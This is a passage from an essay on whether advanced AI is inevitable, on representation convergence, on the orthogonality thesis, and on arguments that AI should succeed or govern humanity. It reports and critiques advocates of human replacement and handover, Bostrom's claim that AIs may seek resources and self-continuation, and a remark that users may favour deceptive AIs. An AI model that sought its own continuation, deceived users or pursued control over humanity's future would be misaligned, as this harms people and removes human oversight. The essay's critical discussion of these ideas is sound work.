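Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are the real test, because they have no substitute. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do, although many others have the wealth and expertise to build them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Treaties and protection by nuclear-armed allies have probably contributed to this restraint. So although governments failed to prevent nuclear weapons from existing, they have had considerable success in limiting their spread.

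The fifth step is the most persuasive. If an AI system can do a job well without supervision, a company can run thousands of copies, whereas a tool still needs a worker to use it. In 2025, Drago could point out that AI agents were unreliable and that tools for human workers were more useful. That argument has weakened, because agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He also argues that tools may improve faster because they have more individual customers, just as solar panels became cheaper when governments subsidised them and manufacturers gained experience. But companies that sell agents also learn from their customers.

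Still, being able to automate every task doesn't guarantee that employers will automate every job. Computers have played chess better than any human since the late 1990s, but people still pay to watch human players. Voters may also want human judges even if machines make fewer mistakes. Competition makes widespread automation likely where customers care only about the result, but that is a weaker conclusion than the automation of "virtually all human jobs".

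### Whether, when, in what form and under whose control

*Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to Mechanize, partly defends its view, agreeing that technology strongly shapes societies and that advanced AI is coming. But it points out that plenty of water never reaches the lowest valley. Some stays in mountain lakes, and some has been frozen in glaciers for over a million years. The route also matters. India, Canada and Australia would all have become independent of Britain eventually, but Canada and Australia did so gradually and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died.

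The essay's concern about AI stems from this determinism. Governments that no longer need their citizens' work may have less reason to treat them well, so it matters who controls the technology. The essay also considers the harm delay could do, such as the people who would die in road accidents if unions kept self-driving cars off the roads.

Calling a technology inevitable therefore combines claims about whether it will be built, who will build it and when. Once chemists in Berlin had split uranium in 1938, somebody was probably going to build an atomic bomb. But it mattered a great deal that the United States built one before Nazi Germany could, and that it did so while Japan was still at war.

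Policy can have a large effect on when a technology arrives, even if it is almost certain to arrive eventually. Suppose that each year, a technology that hasn't yet arrived has a 20% chance of doing so. The chance that it arrives within ten years is 89%. If a policy halves the yearly chance to 10%, this falls to 65%, and the average wait rises from five years to ten. The chance of arrival within 50 years is above 99% in both cases, so a long-run forecast would barely show the policy's effect, even though it gives society an average of five more years to prepare.

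Other critics of Mechanize stress that a single person can sometimes change history. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and his superiors had retaliated, there might be no AI industry today. Any forecast that AI is inevitable must therefore at least assume that no such catastrophe happens first. But Petrov's decision doesn't show that one person can greatly change how technology develops in a world that avoids catastrophe, since other inventors can often make up for the loss of one person or for a bad decision.

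### Does human evolution show that AI is feasible?

Barnett and colleagues assume that a machine could in principle perform any task. A traditional argument for this is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to do it too. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this argument ignores an observation selection effect, because we would find that intelligence had evolved on our planet however unlikely that was. If evolution succeeds on only one suitable planet in a trillion, engineers who copied its methods might have to simulate about a trillion planets to succeed once.

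Shulman and Bostrom thought the argument could still hold, at least in part, despite this objection. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. People who reject that assumption can look at animals outside our lineage. Some species had to evolve enough intelligence to ask the question, but that didn't require crows and octopuses to become good at solving problems. Their abilities are therefore evidence that the path from a simple nervous system to fairly clever behaviour isn't extraordinarily hard. They are weaker evidence about how hard it was to evolve the first nervous systems or human language.

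Even if intelligence evolved easily, copying the process could take too much computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating all the nervous systems in evolutionary history would take far more than anyone was likely to have within a century. Engineers would need shortcuts, and the argument from evolution doesn't establish that they will find them.

AI systems can now do advanced research, which settles much of the question of feasibility. The selection effect doesn't apply to them, because people would still be here to notice if AI research had failed. But engineers took a shortcut by training these systems on text that humans wrote, rather than repeating evolution's search, so the systems' success doesn't show that intelligence was likely to evolve. The original argument still has some force for abilities that machines lack. The human brain proves that a physical system can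 have these abilities, but the selection effect makes it hard to infer how difficult they are to produce.

### One company's delay and a coordinated halt

A company could try to slow AI down by pausing its own work, but the length of the delay depends on how close its rivals are. Suppose three companies would reach a dangerous capability after 12, 13 and 14 months. If only the first pauses for six months, the second still gets there after 13 months, so the pause delays the capability by one month.

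That month is only the length of the delay. The pause could be worth much more if the first company used its six months to prevent a serious accident.

Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of conditional forecast, which estimates how a decision would change the outcome. A government that knows an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell from that figure whether its own policy would make the event more or less likely.

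One company's delay has little effect, but a coordinated halt could achieve more. If all three companies pause for six months, the world gains six months instead of one. A coordinated halt could still fail because the companies might cheat or others might overtake them, but those problems differ from the ones that limit a single company. The leading AI developers have not yet tried such a halt.

Whether companies would join a pause depends partly on what they expect of each other. Suppose two companies each assign a value of 3 to both pausing, 2 to racing alone, 1 to both racing and 0 to pausing alone. Each does better by pausing if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will pause too. If both believe the race is inevitable, both will race, and their belief will seem to have been right. Fisher and Severini think that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because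 enough powerful competitors believed it was. But beliefs matter this much only if neither company gains too much from racing alone. If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, each company does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do, and a pause would need outside enforcement.

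## Forecasts of what future minds will be like

Someone can be confident that advanced AI is coming without knowing what kind of mind it will be. Some researchers expect all capable AI systems to end up with much the same picture of the world, and researchers have begun to test this claim. Others think these systems are humanity's rightful successors. That claim also depends on a judgement about value, and it doesn't follow from the first, because two minds can see the world alike and want very different things.

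### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, turns each input into a long list of numbers that work like coordinates. A good network usually puts similar inputs close together, so two photographs of spaniels will be closer to each other than to a photograph of a bridge. This arrangement is the network's representation of its inputs.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. Huh and colleagues compare images and text to two sets of shadows, and think that networks trained on either will converge on the same statistical model of the reality behind them. They say that this convergence has an endpoint.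 Training moves each network towards it by reducing errors, so the explanation doesn't require a cause in the future.

The coordinates of two networks can't be compared directly, since one may use 1,000 numbers and another 4,000, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours. With 1,000 captioned photographs, for example, a vision model picks out the ten photographs most similar to each one, and a language model picks out the ten captions most similar to that photograph's caption. The score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. It can range from 0 to 1, and unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance.

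Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models, but the similarity reached only 0.16. In the example with ten neighbours, that is an average of 1.6 in common, which is far more than chance would produce, though most of the neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

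They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to produce simple solutions. They also prove that convergence would occur in a simplified world. The proof uses pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If snow and sledges each appear in 10% of scenes, chance would put them together in 1%. If they appear together in 4%, the ratio is 4 and the pointwise mutual information is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. One common type of training produces representations in which the similarity between two things matches this quantity, apart from a constant. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, the quantity would be the same for pictures as for words, so networks trained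 on either would learn the same pattern of similarities.

Real descriptions leave things out, and no photograph can show that somebody believes in freedom of speech. Still, the proof seems to capture something true. Huh and colleagues found that the representations in language and vision models were more alike when captions were more detailed. They also found that programs arrange colours in roughly the same way whether they learn from which words occur together or from which colours occur together in images, and that both arrangements resemble how humans perceive colour.

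### How much of the agreement is real?

Gröger and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher for similarity just because they are larger. After the researchers corrected for this, language and vision models still matched in which items were close neighbours, but most of the apparent similarity in overall arrangement disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) partly restores the original claim. It reports that, even after such a correction, models have similar relations across the whole set of items, and that the similarity is generally greater for larger models. The similarity weakens as the test gets closer to requiring the same distances. Two hand-drawn maps might likewise both show Leeds closer to York than to London but give different distances between the cities.

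*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a more awkward result from language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On another measure of similarity, which also has a maximum of 1, trained models scored 0.612, but untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864. The untrained models had learned nothing about reality, so their similarity must have had another source, such as their shared design. The texts used for the comparison probably contributed too. An untrained network may do little to rearrange its inputs, so two of them would look alike because both preserve similarities already present in the text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain the agreement, because every representation depends on the input data too.

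The trained models in *Convergence Without Understanding* also reasoned differently even where their representations were similar. The study compares them to mammals, whose brains process the edges in an image in much the same way but plan and make decisions very differently.

Agreement between models also doesn't prove that they have found the truth. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, two vision models may both learn to recognise cows partly by the grass, and so agree because they learned the same shortcut. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly warns that relying on the hypothesis risks mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine representation.

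Repeated outcomes are less independent when they have a common inheritance, such as the shared genes behind octopus and vertebrate eyes. Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of text and use the same basic design, the transformer. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

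The same problem affects comparisons with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that if brains also share the ideal representation, larger models and models trained on both images and text should match recordings of brain activity more closely. But human brains produced the text, so a match might only show that the models had learned to imitate their source. A system that learned from its own sensors and movements would be a better test. Huh and colleagues say that robotics has not yet shown the same convergence, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the question as largely unexplored for systems that predict the effects of actions.

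### The hardware lottery

Models may also resemble each other because they run on similar chips. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are a good example. In 1986 researchers popularised the standard method for training networks with several layers, but large networks remained impractical for decades. Video games created a market for graphics chips that do many simple calculations at once, which is also what neural networks need. In 2012 a network trained on two of these chips won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin. The transformer, introduced in 2017, suits such chips particularly well because during training it can process all the words in a passage at the same time, whereas many earlier language networks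 had to process them in order.

Hooker argues that specialised chips are making it increasingly costly to pursue ideas that don't fit them. This is a case of Arthur's increasing returns, because companies design chips for the most popular kind of network, which gives researchers more reason to use it. If video games had needed different chips, today's leading models might be just as similar to each other but share a different design.

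It is less clear whether they would also represent the world differently. The most capable vision models that Huh and colleagues compared had similar representations despite their different designs and training goals. An idea that loses the hardware lottery may also succeed later. Neural networks were out of favour for many years before they succeeded, and Hooker argues partly that unsuitable hardware delays good ideas by making them look like failures. The hardware lottery is therefore better evidence that accidents shaped the timing and design of AI than that they shaped how AI represents the world.

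### Intelligence does not fix goals

In the 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A locksmith and a burglar, for example, may understand a lock equally well but have different goals. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and if intelligence and goals are pictured as two axes at right angles, moving along one doesn't change the position on the other.

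Chess programs show why this is plausible. One part of a traditional program searches through possible moves, and another scores the resulting positions. If a programmer reversed the scores, the program would use the same search to lose as quickly as possible. A more powerful search would make the program better at losing, and nothing in the search would change its goal to winning.

Bostrom allows for some exceptions, since a very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a system whose goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent. The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't predict that AI systems will have strange goals, or that every goal is equally likely. Bostrom does expect systems to converge on seeking resources and continued existence, because these are useful for almost any goal. Systems with very different goals might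 therefore compete with people for the same land and energy.

The main objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and act accordingly. This requires that reason can discover moral truths and that anyone who knows them will want to follow them. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the idea more plausible by imagining a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He makes no factual mistake, but his preference still seems irrational, so perhaps reason sets some limits on what we can rationally want.

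Bostrom answers that "intelligence" in the thesis means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. The man might be excellent at all of these and use them to move his pain to Tuesdays. Parfit may be right that a fully rational being would not have such a goal, but engineers could still build a very capable system that did. The objection succeeds only if planning skill requires the right motives, and chess programs and clever criminals both suggest that it doesn't.

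The LessWrong writer A. Nobody adds that human morality evolved as an adaptation to social life, and that AI systems have not gone through that process. That is true, but current systems learn from text full of human moral judgements, and companies train them further to behave well. Intelligence and decent values may therefore often go together in practice. But the link comes from the training, and a company with other aims could train a system differently.

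### Sutton and Faggella on succession

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), thinks AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. He gives four reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

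The last step of Sutton's argument is the weakest. People have far more power than chimpanzees, but power among people depends on property, laws and allies as well as intelligence. A very large gap in intelligence might outweigh the other factors, depending on how much control people keep over the machines. The first step is also weaker than it looks, because countries have limited the spread of nuclear weapons without agreeing on how to run the world.

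Sutton sees the change as one of four great stages of the universe, in which dust makes stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life gives rise to designed beings. People can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but designers who understand it can change it deliberately. He admits that succession could turn out well or badly, and wants any change to be voluntary. He says it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as something alien. Patel accepts the four stages but replies that we could have reason to worry about AIs even if they were our kin. He says we would worry about handing power to future humans if they were going to be Nazis, and that parents try to give their children good values even if they don't plan the children's careers.

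Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, makes a more explicit moral case. He told Sutner, in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, that humanity would probably "fade out" soon after artificial general intelligence arrives. He doubts we will have much control over this but hopes we can arrange "a nice way of bowing out". In his view, AI's moral aim should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it govern in their place.

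Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an argument Faggella made at a symposium in New York in September 2025. He compared the capacity for experience and moral value to a flame, and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and produce kinds of bliss and value that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? On this view, a powerful machine without experiences would presumably not carry the flame.

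### From "evolution leads to AI" to "AI should replace us"

Public arguments for succession often run the forecast and the moral case together. Sutton's abstract for a talk called *The future of AI* presents AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, and concludes that people should therefore welcome it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". With the missing steps filled in, the argument goes roughly like this:

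1. Evolution tends to produce more complex and intelligent beings.
2. AI continues this trend.
3. AI will therefore surpass people and take their place.
4. The beings that come later in this trend are more valuable.
5. We should help more valuable beings to replace less valuable ones.
6. So we should help AI to replace us.

The first three steps are factual claims, and someone could accept them all and still reject the conclusion, because the fourth and fifth are moral premises that facts about evolution can't establish. According to the orthogonality thesis, a more intelligent being might care only about something trivial. It might also have no experiences at all. Such a being could come later in the trend and still be worth much less than a human being.

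Inevitability doesn't support the fifth step. The Sun will eventually make Earth too hot for people, but nobody has a duty to speed up the warming. Even if AI were inevitable and more valuable than us, it might be wrong to let it replace us. Parents who expected their next child to be happier than their first would not be entitled to get rid of the first.

In an October 2026 post reproduced in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), Elon Musk called humanity a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software, and it has that function because a programmer wrote it to do that. Human beings exist because their ancestors survived and reproduced, and leading to AI didn't help any of them do so. If people do produce a superintelligence, that won't have been their function, just as noses can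 hold up glasses without having that function.

### A case that doesn't rest on evolution

Defenders of succession can give up the appeal to evolution and argue only from the value of future minds. The philosopher Derek Shiller does this in a passage quoted in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025). He argues that resources are finite, and that those sustaining human lives might do more good by sustaining artificial creatures with better lives. When that becomes true, he says, we should choose to have artificial children instead of natural ones and so bring about our own extinction. This would not require killing anyone, so it avoids the worst part of the comparison with parents.

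Suppose resources could support either 10 billion people with a welfare of 1 each, or 100 billion artificial minds with a welfare of 2 each. Total welfare would be 10 billion in the first case and 200 billion in the second. If we should always choose the higher total, we should choose the artificial minds, even if evolution has no direction.

This is a much better argument than the one from evolution, but if artificial minds feel nothing, their total welfare is zero. On these figures, their expected total is still higher than humanity's if there is more than a 5% chance that they have welfare. That is a strange basis for an irreversible decision, since people could first live alongside such minds and try to find out whether they do. The argument also assumes that only total welfare matters, regardless of who has it. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, reject this, holding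 that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it. They consider a successor only in the case where some other threat has already brought us to the brink of extinction.

*Why I Am Not a Successionist* objects to replacement even by better beings. In its example, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. This differs from the chimpanzees' own descendants gradually becoming cleverer. Someone who cares only about total welfare will see no important difference, but many people care what happens to their own descendants, and that isn't obviously a mistake.

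Vox's article asks to whom the new minds would be more valuable, since value is always value to someone. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to judge value from the universe's point of view, but it is less effective against Shiller, because a happy artificial mind's life would be valuable to that mind.

### Torres's criticism

The philosopher Émile Torres calls these views "pro-extinctionism" and accuses their defenders of using words in ways that hide this. Some define "humanity" to include any posthuman descendants, so our species could die out without "human extinction" occurring. Torres therefore distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Someone who promises to prevent human extinction may mean only final extinction.

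The distinction is useful because it exposes an ambiguity about whether a proposed future includes people. But it doesn't refute Shiller, who says openly that humans should go extinct.

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres adds that succession by independent AIs is only one version of the idea. Others hope to become posthuman themselves, for example by copying their minds into computers. Some of them say ordinary people could live alongside posthumans, but Torres finds this totally implausible, because we would be useless to posthumans and use up resources they wanted.

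That is a serious risk, though Torres overstates it. The prediction depends on posthumans keeping only what is useful to them. If intelligence doesn't determine goals, they might value us for our own sake, as people protect some animals that bring them no benefit. But people have also driven many species to extinction without hating them, so the outcome would depend heavily on what the posthumans wanted.

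### Handing over control

People could also survive but lose control. Critics use the word "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should give an extremely powerful AI control over its future. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an AI developer who doesn't want this but sees no other option once superintelligence exists, "which we cannot stop at this point". The developer sees no choice because they treat the arrival of superintelligence as certain. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the known alternatives are at least as bad if superintelligence is built, but concludes that companies should not build it.

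Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports a handover. Williams (2026) disputes this in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, citing Amodei's own writing and more explicit statements by other company leaders. A defence of the idea published by Forethought, a research organisation, argues that people should worry mainly about handing moral decisions to the wrong kind of AI.

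### Wright's *The God Test*

Robert Wright thinks that evolution may have a purpose, but this does not lead him to welcome a handover to AI. According to Rozenshtein and Wright (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, his book *The God Test* (2026) treats AI as a threshold on the scale of the entire history of life, but makes the result depend on what people do. Scialabba (2026) traces the reasoning to Wright's earlier book *Nonzero*, which argued that growing complexity favours cooperation because it creates more situations in which both sides can gain. Two countries racing to build dangerous AI could both gain by slowing down, but they can still fail to agree to do so. Wright therefore calls for international governance and moral growth, and told Fortune (2026) that he isn't sure we have shown ourselves qualified to play God.

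Wright believes in a trend without a guaranteed endpoint, so his forecast doesn't assume that a direction makes the outcome inevitable. It also relies less on the trend. If the outcome depends on whether governments cooperate, someone who sees no direction in evolution could support the same policies for the same reasons.

Wright doesn't assume that selection will favour good minds either. In a passage quoted in Bayesian Investor's *The God Test* (2026), he points out that people like AIs that resemble them and will use them as friends, therapists and legal representatives, roles in which people are often not fully honest. Users may therefore favour AIs that deceive. Like natural selection, this pressure works without foresight, but users can foresee its effects and choose differently.
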